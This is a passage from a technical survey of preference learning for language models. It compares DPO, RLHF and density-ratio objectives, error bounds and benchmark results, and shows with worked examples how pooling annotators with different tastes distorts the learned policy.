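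*SimPO* (2024) provides some evidence from real models. Its method has no reference model and uses a length-normalised rule. Removing the normalisation hurt results more than any other change tested. It also produced a strong positive correlation between answer length and reward, and the model tended to write longer answers. This is the direction the formula predicts, but it would also happen if the preferred answers in the data tended to be longer, so the experiment doesn't establish that a mismatch caused it.

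### One trained model, two descriptions

Suppose DPO at β = 1 has produced the policy (0.46, 0.35, 0.19). If annotators follow the Luce rule with p* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the policy is a compromise between their preferences and the reference model. If they instead judge how much each answer improves on the reference model, as DPO's rule implies, then p* is (0.46, 0.35, 0.19) and the policy matches it. The comparisons, the loss and the trained network are the same in both cases. Dumoulin and colleagues conclude that whether a policy converges to p* depends as much on assumptions about the annotators as on the algorithm.

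The choices are consistent with any p* that has no zero probabilities, provided that we set f = 1 and g(x) = Ω*(x) − log p*(x). For example, the annotator's real preferences could be (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the reverse of the usual estimate. A bias of ln 6 towards A and ln 6 against C would then produce exactly the same choices.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a similar result for behaviour in general. It describes a person as a reward function combined with a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The paper argues that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't identify the right reward function, because the simplest explanations include absurd ones, such as a person who wants nothing and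 would act the same way whatever the reward. Reversing both the reward and the planner also gives an explanation about as simple as the original. The argument about simplicity is less formal than the theorem, since simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it.

They conclude that inferring preferences requires normative assumptions that observation can't supply. In preference training, f and g correspond to the planner. A developer who sets g = 0 assumes that everything affecting an annotator's choice is part of their preference. That may be a sensible default, but it is doubtful for influences such as length or a confident tone, which annotators themselves might call biases.

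Data other than choices can settle part of the question. *Time will tell* (2018), an economics paper, notes that noisy choices reveal nothing about preferences without assumptions about the noise, and shows that response times can replace some of those assumptions. If the noise is symmetric, response times can also reveal preferences between options that nobody has compared. This is evidence about the annotator's score Ω*, but it doesn't show how much of the score comes from p* and how much from g.

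Robotics-style tasks offer a more practical test, because researchers can judge a theory of how people choose by how well the resulting policy performs. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compares two theories of how people choose between short segments of behaviour. People compare the total reward in each segment under the first theory, and how far each segment falls short of the best possible decisions under the second. With human data, the second theory led to better-performing reward functions. A sequel, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), shows that if people choose in the second way but a developer assumes the first, the developer treats a measure of how good each decision was as if it were the reward. Researchers have no comparable check on p* for text, because it is unclear what a policy would have to do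 well to show that p* was right.

### What a change of rule cannot do

Changing f and g adds no information about the annotator, because every optimum in this section is a function of the same scores Ω*. In the example, dividing DPO's policy at β = 1 by the reference model gives the proportions 6:3:1, just as fitting the plain Luce rule would. Changing the rule can also magnify errors. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 in the estimated gap between two scores changes the odds between the answers by a factor of 2.7.

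A choice rule also cannot determine the probability of an answer that no annotator has seen. This limitation, already described for the plain Luce rule, remains in DPO even though DPO's rule includes the reference model. If annotators compare only A and B, DPO at β = 1 sets the odds between A and B at 4 to 3. But the loss uses only the reference model's odds between those two answers, so it does not keep C's probability near its original 0.5.

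*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) connects this freedom to likelihood displacement, in which preferred answers lose probability during training. It proposes a penalty that keeps the total probability of the compared answers near its original level. If the total stayed exactly the same, the policy would be (0.29, 0.21, 0.5). The penalty used by Hu and colleagues also fixes the probability of C, and at a very small weight it gives (0.33, 0.17, 0.5). In both cases, the probability of C comes from the reference model and does not depend on the annotators' choices.

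The formula for DPO's optimum also assumes that each answer sometimes loses to the other. Many datasets contain only two answers per prompt and a single choice between them, so the preferred answer has won every recorded comparison. Hu and colleagues point out that DPO's loss then keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β, and that the reference model has no effect on the optimum. Any influence the reference model has in practice comes from limits on training, such as early stopping.

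## Fitting the distribution from finite data, with and without reinforcement learning

The formulas for the optimal policy assume unlimited comparisons. With a finite dataset, a developer also has to choose a way of estimating p*. The most obvious way is to fine-tune a model by maximum likelihood, as in pretraining, on the answers that won their comparisons. This fails because, as the data grow, the model approaches the distribution of winning answers, called the winner density, which differs from p* even when annotators follow the Luce rule exactly.

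### Why the winners are not a sample from p*

If both answers in a pair come independently from a proposal distribution q, the winner density is

p_w(x) = 2 q(x) W(x),

where W(x) is the chance that x beats an answer drawn from q, and a pair of identical answers counts as half a win. Suppose q is uniform over A, B and C. For A, W is the average of 1/2, 2/3 and 6/7, or 0.675, so p_w(A) = 2 × 1/3 × 0.675 = 0.45. The full winner density is (0.45, 0.35, 0.20), whereas p* is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). A model that imitates the winners would therefore give C twice as often as p* does.

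The distortion depends on where the pairs come from. If they are drawn from the reference model (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the winner density is (0.29, 0.36, 0.35), and the annotator's favourite, A, becomes the least common winner. A appears in only 36% of the comparisons, so its share of the winners would be only 0.36 even if it won all of them.

Larger choice sets reduce the problem. If annotators picked the best of many uniformly drawn answers and still obeyed Luce's axiom, the distribution of winners would approach p* as the sets grew. With pairs, a developer has to correct for the opponents each answer met. The Bradley-Terry likelihood depends on the outcomes only through each answer's number of wins, so a developer who also knows how often each pair appeared can look for the p* that predicts the observed numbers of wins.

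### Recovering p* from the slope of the winner density

Mikkola and colleagues make this correction for continuous quantities, such as an expert's belief about which settings of a learning algorithm will work well. They use the gradient of the log-density, which points in the direction where the density rises fastest. Statisticians call this gradient the score, but it is unrelated to a reward model's score.

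Assume for now that the pairs come from a uniform distribution, and let P be the probability that x beats a given opponent. A small step that raises log p*(x) by some amount raises P by P(1 − P)/s times that amount, where s is the noise scale (1/γ). Averaging over all opponents gives

∇ log p*(x) = τ(x) ∇ log p_w(x), with τ(x) = s × average of P / average of P(1 − P).

The two gradients therefore point the same way and differ only in length. Mikkola and colleagues call τ the tempering field. With s = 1, τ is 1.1 at a point that wins 10% of its comparisons, 2 at a point that wins half, and 10 at a point that wins 90%. The winner density is flattest, relative to p*, near the peaks of p*, because a point that already wins nearly every comparison can't win many more, however steeply p* rises around it.

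To apply the formula, Mikkola and colleagues train a diffusion model on the winners and losers together, which gives the gradient of the log winner density. They train a second network to estimate the ratio p*(x′)/p*(x) by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the choices, and compute τ from this ratio. They then draw samples by moving points along the rescaled gradient with a little added noise. If the pairs come from a non-uniform distribution, they first transform the space so that the distribution becomes uniform.

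On their 2026 conference slides, Mikkola and colleagues contrast this approach with standard inference, which maximises the likelihood of the choices. The two differ only in part, because the approach's second network is also fitted by maximising that likelihood. If this network fits poorly, the correction is too strong or too weak, and they report that the fit has trouble determining the overall scale and the tails.

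The experiments tested the method on simulated experts who followed the Bradley-Terry model, with 1,000 comparisons for each dimension of the problem. The table gives each estimate's Wasserstein distance from the true distribution, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one into the other. The baseline is an earlier method by Mikkola and others, which uses a different kind of generative model and a constant correction. Errors in different rows aren't comparable, because the distributions have different scales.

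| True distribution | Dimensions | Comparisons | Earlier method | New method, constant τ | New method, varying τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two crescents | 2 | 2,000 | 1.29 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Ring | 2 | 2,000 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Single Gaussian | 4 | 4,000 | 6.12 | 1.69 | 1.40 |
| Star shape | 6 | 6,000 | 2.25 | 1.55 | 1.28 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 10 | 10,000 | 1.41 | 1.10 | 1.33 |
| Single Gaussian | 16 | 16,000 | 5.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

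In two and four dimensions, the new method at least halves the error. The advantage shrinks to 9% in sixteen dimensions. In ten dimensions, a constant correction does better than the varying one, apparently because the program overestimated τ and made the distribution too narrow.

In a less artificial test, they asked the language model Claude 3 Haiku 220 questions about which of two descriptions, each with eight features, better fitted houses in California. The estimated distribution resembled real housing data in some respects, such as the shapes of the income and room-count distributions, which is encouraging for so few questions. But any difference from the housing data could come from the method or from the model's mistaken beliefs.

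The method doesn't transfer directly to language models, because an answer is a string of discrete tokens and there is no gradient to rescale. Mikkola and colleagues propose applying it to image generators instead. They also warn that sharp estimates become nearly impossible when p* occupies a much smaller region than the distribution that supplies the pairs, as it can with text.

### Preferred and rejected answers as two samples

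Another group of methods drops the choice rule and treats the preferred and rejected answers as samples from two distributions, p⁺ and p⁻. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, assume that the reference model is a mixture of the two,

π_ref = t p⁺ + (1 − t) p⁻,

where t is the share of the reference model's answers that people label as preferred. If we divide by p⁺, the ratio p⁻/p⁺ becomes a function of π_ref/p⁺. Replacing p⁺ with the policy gives a classifier that distinguishes preferred from rejected answers, and the policy equals p⁺ when the classifier is perfect. The method needs only single answers with a good or bad label, so it can use data that contain no comparisons.

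Higuchi and Suzuki prove that the policy converges to p⁺ whatever process produced the labels, even if annotators have cyclic preferences, which no Bradley-Terry model can represent. But p⁺ is a different target from p*, which makes the guarantee less valuable than it seems. If the reference model generates pairs and a developer splits them into winners and losers, the mixture assumption holds exactly with t = 1/2, and p⁺ is the winner density, (0.29, 0.36, 0.35) for A, B and C. If people instead label each response separately, and approve of A 90% of the time, B 60% and C 20%, then p⁺ is proportional to the reference probability times the approval rate, which gives (0.39, 0.39, 0.22). The policy still produces C 22% of the time, even though people reject it 80% of the time.

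The method is also unstable because p⁻/p⁺ has no upper limit. An answer that is common among the rejected answers and rare among the preferred ones can therefore dominate an update. Higuchi and Suzuki stabilise training by transforming the loss, but Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) point out in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* that the guarantee doesn't cover the transformed loss. They instead estimate p⁺/π_ref, which can't exceed 1/t, and this stabilises training without a transformation. The same bound limits the target, so at t = 1/2 no answer can become more than twice as probable as it was in the reference model.

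The error bounds for both methods shrink with the square root of the number of labelled answers, and Takahashi and colleagues obtain a much smaller constant. But the bounds apply to the average squared difference between the policy's probabilities and those of p⁺, which is a weak measure for text. If every preferred answer has a probability below 10^−20, a policy that never produces them has an error below 10^−40.

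The experiments are more informative than the bounds. Takahashi and colleagues measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers against those of a baseline model. On a dataset with one labelled answer per prompt, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached 17.3% with their method and 15.7% with Higuchi and Suzuki's. When every prompt had both a preferred and a rejected answer, the two methods performed about equally. DPO, which used the same answers as pairs, did better on small Qwen models and worse on one of the Llama models.

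A density-ratio method can also keep the Bradley-Terry choice rule. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) keeps it and matches the ratio between the policy's probabilities for the winning and losing answers, with an extra term that penalises unsafe answers. In this sense, DPO is also a density-ratio method, based on logistic regression.

### One assumption and three objectives

*Beyond RLHF* opposes treating reward as the basic notion but keeps a choice rule. It assumes only that annotators follow the Luce rule with an exponent γ, which the developer has to set, and that the distribution behind their choices is π*, the policy the developer wants. It derives three training objectives from this assumption.

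The first, preference maximum likelihood, uses the policy as its own reward model, as inclusive learning does, but with the exponent. It minimises the average of

−log σ(γ log(π(x_w) / π(x_l))).

In practice, the paper adds a KL penalty towards the reference model. DPO instead puts the reference model inside the choice rule, so it has no separate penalty.

The second objective, preference distillation, fits a reward model, uses it to predict how often each answer in a pair would win, and trains the policy to reproduce these predicted frequencies. For A against C, for example, a record shows only which answer won on one occasion, whereas an accurate reward model gives the probability 0.857. The reward model can also label pairs that no annotator has seen. The policy is trained by ordinary gradient descent on a classification loss, so it doesn't need a reinforcement learning algorithm.

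The third objective, reverse KL, minimises KL(π ‖ π*), which amounts to maximising the fitted reward plus γ times the entropy bonus from preference matching. Adding a KL penalty gives the usual RLHF objective plus the entropy term, and setting γ to zero then gives ordinary RLHF.

Without the entropy term, the earlier dilemma over β remains. For a reference model of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and an annotator with p* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), RLHF comes closest to p* at β ≈ 0.63, where the optimum is (0.486, 0.485, 0.028). The forward KL from p* is then 0.11, and more data cannot reduce it.

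A small simulation in the paper, with ten prompts, ten answers to each, and up to 65,536 comparisons, shows the same effect. RLHF's error levelled off above zero even though the researchers tuned β separately for every sample size, while the reverse KL method's error kept falling. But the reverse KL method used the simulated annotators' true value of γ, 0.5, which a developer could not infer from real comparisons.

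### Error bounds and coverage

For each of its three objectives, *Beyond RLHF* proves that the forward KL from π* to the learned policy is at most a constant divided by n, the number of comparisons. Doubling the data therefore halves the bound. Earlier analysis of similar objectives gave a slower rate, 1/√n. The proofs leave out the KL penalty and assume that the set of policies the developer searches contains π*, which is false when the network is too limited to represent π*.

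The constants depend on coverage, which describes how well the answers in the data represent those that π* would give. Suppose a policy's implied reward is wrong only for A. Its average squared error is 2.5 times as large under p*, which produces A 60% of the time, as under the reference model, which produces A 20% of the time. If the reference model produced A only 1% of the time, this ratio would be 59. The coverage constant, C, is the largest such ratio over all candidates in the search.

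Let Π be the set of candidate policies and 𝓡 the set of candidate reward models. Ignoring shared factors and the dependence on the confidence level, the bounds are

| Objective | Bound on the forward KL |
|---|---|
| Preference maximum likelihood | C_Π ln\|Π\| / (γ²n) |
| Preference distillation on the same pairs | C_Π ln\|Π\| / (γ²n) |
| Preference distillation on pairs from a better base model | (C₀ ln\|Π\| + C_𝓡 ln\|𝓡\|) / (γ²n) |
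| Reverse KL | ln\|Π\| / n + C_𝓡 ln\|𝓡\| / (γ²n) |

C₀ is the coverage constant for the better base model's answers. The amount of data needed to choose among the members of a set grows with the logarithm of the set's size. In the first two rows, poor coverage multiplies the data needed to choose a whole policy. With reverse KL, it multiplies only the data needed to choose a reward model, because the policy then learns from its own answers.

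Suppose γ = 1, ln|Π| = 1,000 and ln|𝓡| = 100, and both sets have a coverage constant of 50. The bound is then 50,000/n for preference maximum likelihood and 6,000/n for reverse KL. The paper offers this difference as the first theoretical confirmation that RLHF outperforms methods such as DPO. The advantage comes entirely from the premise that reward models are easier to learn than policies. If the two sets were equally large, with ln|𝓡| also 1,000, the bound for reverse KL would be slightly higher than the bound for preference maximum likelihood, at 51,000/n.

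Even with that premise, the comparison is only suggestive. A lower upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower error, and the table leaves out enormous shared factors, which grow exponentially with the range of log-probabilities that the candidate policies assign. If these log-probabilities can differ from their average by 10, a modest amount for text, the factor in the first bound is about 10^35. The authors list reducing this dependence as future work. The bound for reverse KL also assumes that the search for the best policy has no sampling error, whereas in practice reinforcement learning uses only a limited number of answers and may not find the optimum.

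### The summarisation and chat experiments

*Beyond RLHF* compares each new objective with its closest existing counterpart. For distillation, that counterpart is REBEL, which fits differences in the policy's log-ratios to differences in reward with a squared loss. The researchers trained two sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, to summarise Reddit posts. On 600 test posts, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human-written one.

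The appendix describes which answers each method trained on, and this matters for interpreting the results. In the table, "fresh" answers are those the current policy generates during training.

| Method | Reward model | PPO | Answers used in training | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters | Win rate, 6.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | No | Fixed pairs | 47.3% | 55.6% |
| Preference maximum likelihood | No | No | Fixed pairs, plus fresh answers for the KL penalty | 49.1% | 59.0% |
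| REBEL | Yes | No | Fresh | 71.0% | 82.5% |
| Preference distillation | Yes | No | Fresh | 73.8% | 83.9% |
| RLHF | Yes | Yes | Fresh | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| Reverse KL | Yes | Yes | Fresh | 73.0% | 84.0% |

The gap of more than 20 points between the first two methods and the other four is far too large to be chance. The differences among those four are small. With 600 test posts, a win rate near 73% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the results for the smaller model are little evidence that distillation is better than reverse KL or RLHF.

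These figures don't show that any method recovered π*. Preference maximum likelihood and distillation should share a target, but they used exponents of 0.01 and 0.1 respectively. If people prefer one summary to another by 2 to 1, π* gives the first 1,024 times the probability of the second with an exponent of 0.1, and about 10^30 times with an exponent of 0.01. The reverse KL run had an entropy weight of 0.01 and a KL penalty of 0.05, so its objective was close to RLHF's. The researchers also sampled the test summaries at a temperature of 0.1 for DPO and preference maximum likelihood and 0.7 for the other methods. A temperature below 1 makes a model favour its most probable tokens, so none of the summaries came from the distribution the model had learned.

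The experiment does establish that objectives derived from the density view can compete with the usual ones. The chat results also support this. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested it on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts.

| Method | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
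| Before preference training | 29.6% | 26.8% |
| DPO | 44.7% | 45.1% |
| Preference maximum likelihood | 53.2% | 46.5% |
| REBEL | 52.0% | 39.8% |
| Preference distillation | 54.5% | 41.9% |

The four trained models scored almost the same on a third benchmark, MT-Bench. The reward-model methods' large advantage in summarisation did not reappear on these benchmarks. Preference maximum likelihood nearly equalled distillation on AlpacaEval and beat it on Arena Hard, even though it trained without fresh answers. It had used them only for its KL penalty, which the researchers set to zero in this experiment.

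### Reinforcement learning, fresh answers or the reward model?

The summarisation results show that the large gap did not depend on using a reinforcement learning algorithm, because REBEL and distillation did as well as the methods that used PPO. Using fresh answers only in the KL penalty also made little difference. Preference maximum likelihood, which did this, stayed closer to the reference model than DPO (a KL divergence of 31 instead of 64 for the smaller model), but its win rate was only 1.8 points higher.

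The experiment can't separate the two remaining explanations, because every method with a reward model also trained on fresh answers. A useful test would distil the reward model on the original fixed pairs. The theory gives the same bound for this version as for preference maximum likelihood, so it predicts little improvement. The methods also differed in computing time. DPO took about 3 hours and preference maximum likelihood about 6, while the other four methods took about two and a half days on the same hardware.

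It is puzzling that fresh answers help in RLHF. They are scored by a reward model fitted to the original comparisons, not by annotators, so the scores contain no new information about people's preferences. A method that used the original pairs perfectly would gain nothing from fresh answers.

One possible explanation is that judging an answer is easier than writing one. *Beyond RLHF* cites *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), which examines the value of reinforcement learning in fine-tuning, for the view that this is true of language models. Suppose annotators prefer summaries that name the main person in a post. A reward model can learn this rule from a modest number of examples. A policy has to change its next-token probabilities in many contexts, and many policies fit the same pairs equally well. Training on the reward model's scores restricts the search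 to policies that do well under a simple rule.

Sampling fresh answers can also constrain the probability of an answer that annotators never compared, such as C when the pairs contain only A and B. If the policy starts to produce C, the reward model scores it. A reward model that generalises well from similar answers will push C's probability in the right direction, but one that overrates C will make the policy produce it more often.

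A more controlled comparison keeps the training method the same and changes only the pairs. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO in two rounds. In each round, the pairs came either from UltraFeedback or from the model's own current answers. The same preference model, PairRM, chose the winners in both cases. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval.

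| Pairs used | Llama-3 (8 billion parameters) | Zephyr (7 billion) | Phi-2 (2.7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| One round, fixed | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| One round, fresh | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Two rounds, both fixed | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Fixed, then fresh | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

Fresh pairs helped Llama-3 much more than fixed pairs did, and a second round of training on fixed pairs added almost nothing. Phi-2 got worse in its first round of training on its own answers. For Zephyr, fresh pairs were less useful at first and more useful once the model had trained on the fixed pairs.

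Sun and colleagues explain this pattern with two stages. A model first needs diverse pairs to learn what people prefer in general, and later high-quality pairs to refine its answers. These results alone can't confirm the theory, because the researchers also used them to decide which stage each model was in. They therefore propose a separate measurement, which estimates whether the fixed answers or the model's own answers are closer to the text that the preference model favours.

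Coverage offers a similar explanation. Llama-3 had already been trained extensively before the experiment, so its own answers probably included many good ones, and comparing them taught it to distinguish between answers it was likely to give. A weak model seldom produces a good answer, so it learns little about good answers from comparisons among its own outputs. Fixed pairs from other sources can supply good answers.

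However, this experiment measures something different from the gap in the summarisation results. PairRM stood in for the human annotators, so every new pair came with a new judgement from the source whose preferences the model was supposed to learn. RLHF with a fixed reward model gets no new judgements from that source. The gains for Llama-3 are therefore evidence that collecting new comparisons on a model's own answers during training helps. They don't show that a developer who can't do this would gain as much by labelling new answers with a fitted reward model.

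## When several annotators are modelled as one

The methods compared so far fit a single set of preferences, but a real dataset combines choices from many people and often doesn't record who made each one. If those people want different things, the assumed choice rule can be wrong for the dataset even when it is right for every person in it. Dumoulin and colleagues call such an unintended mismatch annotator misspecification, and their main example is a mixed population.

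### One annotator with two tastes, or two annotators with one each

Suppose a café serves coffee iced, lukewarm or hot. One customer's implicit preference distribution over the three is (0.85, 0.14, 0.01), and another's is (0.01, 0.14, 0.85). A third customer likes both extremes, and their distribution is the average of the first two, (0.43, 0.14, 0.43). All three follow the Luce rule. The "pooled" column shows the choices a developer would see if the first two customers answered equally often and nobody recorded which of them gave each answer.

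| Comparison | Iced lover | Hot lover | The two pooled | One customer who likes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iced over lukewarm | 86% | 7% | 46% | 75% |
| Hot over lukewarm | 7% | 86% | 46% | 75% |
| Iced over hot | 99% | 1% | 50% | 50% |

For the customer who likes both, the mixture is inside the choice rule. If w_i is the weight of taste i, then

P(A chosen over B) = Σ w_i p_i(A) / (Σ w_i p_i(A) + Σ w_i p_i(B)).

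For the pooled customers, the mixture is outside it:

P(A chosen over B) = Σ w_i [p_i(A) / (p_i(A) + p_i(B))].

In the second formula, each person casts a full vote in every comparison. The hot lover votes for lukewarm over iced 93% of the time, despite not liking lukewarm coffee much, and these votes cancel most of the iced lover's votes for iced.

Dumoulin and colleagues simulated this with the two-peaked distribution from their earlier experiment. They assigned the narrow peak to an annotator who likes iced coffee and answers 40% of the questions, and the wide peak to one who likes hot coffee and answers the rest. Training had recovered both peaks when they belonged to a single annotator, but with two annotators the fitted model missed both and placed probability on lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator likes.

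They found the same effect in text. The simulated annotators were the language models described earlier, one trained on short sentences and the other on long ones, and both followed the length-normalised rule. When each of 32,768 choices came from one of the two at random, the trained model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator's model did. When the choices came from a single annotator whose distribution was the average of the two, the trained model wrote both short and long sentences. Only the source of the choices differed between the runs, so pooling the annotators caused the medium-length sentences. The experiment can't show how large the effect is with real annotators, whose tastes may overlap much more.

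### Different populations can produce identical choices

A single-annotator model can fit the pooled choices of several annotators perfectly, so a developer cannot rely on a poor fit to detect the problem. In the café example, one annotator with p* = (0.316, 0.367, 0.316) picks iced over lukewarm 46% of the time, hot over lukewarm 46% of the time, and iced over hot half the time, exactly matching the pooled choices of the iced lover and the hot lover. Even with unlimited anonymous pairs, a developer could not tell whether the café has two kinds of customer with strong tastes or one kind who slightly prefers lukewarm coffee.

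*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that the problem can persist no matter how many answers there are. The paper assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as relevance and style. If one half of the population has the same weights as the other but with the signs reversed, a reward gap of z between two answers for one half is −z for the other. Because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, the population splits evenly on every pair, just as it would if everyone were indifferent.

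Both examples depend on symmetry. If the iced lover answers 40% of the questions and the hot lover 60%, the pooled odds are 0.62 for iced over lukewarm and 0.85 for lukewarm over hot. Under the Luce rule, the odds of iced over hot would have to be their product, 0.53, but they are 0.67, so no single p* fits. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) points out that this is the usual result of pooling different Luce annotators. The contradiction is hard to detect, because the discrepancy reaches two standard errors only after about 800 comparisons of each pair, and preference datasets rarely repeat a pair even a few times. Detecting it would also not prove that there were two annotators, since one annotator who follows a different choice rule could cause it too.

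### Hidden context and Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the choices but is not an input to the reward model. Examples are the annotator's identity, the labelling instructions they received, and random lapses in judgement.

When the pairs are uniformly random, a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss provably ranks answers by their Borda count. In voting, a candidate's Borda count is the points it gets for each rival that a voter ranks lower. Here, an answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another answer. This depends on how often people prefer the answer, and only a little on how much they care. People can also sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda count.

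Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. If, for example, the information lowers utility by one unit for 80% of users and raises it by twenty units for the other 20%, mentioning it raises average utility by 3.2 units, but only 20% of the choices favour it.

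Under mild conditions, the learned ranking does match the ranking by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every answer. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm given only the comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous choice rule. *The Sign Estimator* (2026) describes the resulting error as giving weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

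An example by Shirali and colleagues shows how a compromise can win. Three equally common types of user read summaries, with the following rewards.

| Type of user | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but they beat short ones 50.3% of the time and long ones just as often, so Borda count ranks them first. With a uniform reference model and β = 0.1, DPO's optimal policy writes medium summaries 36% of the time. A policy trained on the average reward would write them less than 2% of the time.

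Shirali and colleagues also analysed a survey question that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated rewards for three political groups by assuming a Luce-type rule. Borda count ranked the third of the four options first, although it was no group's favourite. The average reward ranked "not at all likely" first. The disagreement between the two rankings comes from real opinions, but the estimated strengths of preference behind it depend on the assumed rule.

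### Which single policy should a mixed population get?

Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy should maximise the average reward across users. A person's choices determine their rewards only up to a constant. The paper proves that, under weak conditions, a weighted sum plus a constant is the only way to combine users' rewards so that the resulting ranking doesn't depend on those constants. Treating users equally then gives the ordinary average. They add that a policymaker might still have reasons to give disadvantaged people more weight.

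This target doesn't rule out lukewarm coffee. If we treat each customer's log p as their reward, the café example has three candidate policies, assuming a uniform reference model and β = 1 for the second.

| Basis of the policy | Iced | Lukewarm | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous pairs, plain Luce rule | 0.316 | 0.367 | 0.316 |
| Average of the two customers' rewards | 0.284 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Average of their distributions | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.43 |

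Averaging the rewards produces even more lukewarm coffee than fitting the anonymous pairs does. Lukewarm has a reward of −1.97 for both customers, while iced has −0.16 for one and −4.61 for the other, an average of −2.38. If these numbers measure enjoyment, lukewarm is the best drink to serve a customer whose taste is unknown, because the wrong extreme is so unpleasant. Averaging the distributions instead gives each customer their favourite drink about 43% of the time and their least favourite just as often.

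The policy's purpose therefore determines whether the compromise in Dumoulin and colleagues' simulation is a failure. It clearly fails as density estimation, since it matches neither annotator nor their average. It could be a reasonable way to serve strangers, but the developer would have reached it by accident, and the same procedure can also produce a compromise with a lower average reward, as the medium-length summaries show.

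### Mixture models

One remedy is to put the second formula, the mixture of choices, into the model. Dumoulin and colleagues made two copies of the initial model, added slight noise so that they could diverge, and predicted each choice with a weighted average of the two copies' Luce probabilities. In the coffee simulation, this recovered both annotators' distributions without a record of who made each choice.

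The method could work in the simulation because there were many possible temperatures and the annotators were asymmetric. With only three answers, anonymous pairs give three probabilities, too few to determine the five numbers needed to describe two annotators and their shares. Five answers give ten probabilities for nine unknowns, so recovery is possible in principle, though it still fails in special cases, such as when the annotators have exactly opposite tastes. The developer must also know the number of groups in advance. The method failed when Dumoulin and colleagues applied it to the sentence-length experiment. They suggest replacing the fixed groups with a continuous variable, but had not tried this.

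### Choices among three answers

A developer can also ask annotators to choose among all three coffees at once. Together, the iced lover and the hot lover would choose iced, lukewarm and hot coffee in the proportions (0.43, 0.14, 0.43). The single annotator who imitates their pairwise choices would choose them in the proportions (0.316, 0.367, 0.316). The lukewarm shares differ enough that 50 answers would usually distinguish the two cases.

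Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from econometrics to show that such choices can identify the whole distribution of tastes, even if each person answers only once. The result requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features that vary enough across answers. People's tastes must also be independent of which answers they see, and the distribution of tastes must not have extremely heavy tails. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) similarly show that when utilities follow a joint normal distribution, best-of-three choices can determine how the utilities of different answers are correlated across people, while pairwise choices can't.

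Both results assume that the same kind of rule governs choices from two and from three options. This assumption is restrictive, because the psychological evidence mentioned earlier suggests that the Luce rule fits larger sets less well. If people follow a different rule when they see three options, a developer could mistake the change for evidence of distinct groups.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice among two or three phrases. The researchers then trained one model per group with an expectation-maximisation version of DPO. This method alternates between estimating each user's probable group and retraining each group's model on choices weighted by those estimates. The table shows accuracy for each personality.

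| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Three models, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Three models, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Three models, true groups known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped with the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but slightly reduced accuracy for the third personality. Most of the gap between these models and the models with known groups remained. A choice among three contains more information than a choice between two, so some of the gain might have appeared even without opposed groups.

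### Repeated questions and annotator identities

An evenly split vote is more informative if developers record which choices come from the same person. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) separate three explanations for such a split. People may hold lasting opposite preferences, choose at random, or have no preference and answer only because the form requires it. Anonymous forced choices show only the overall split, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

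Asking the same person the same question twice measures lasting disagreement. The iced coffee lover and the hot coffee lover each choose the same drink both times with probability 97.7%, while the single annotator used to model them both does so only half the time. Letting people abstain measures how many have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the two kinds of data together identify all three components, and confirm this on synthetic data. The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their preferences. If people remember their first answer and repeat it for consistency, random choices will look like lasting preferences.

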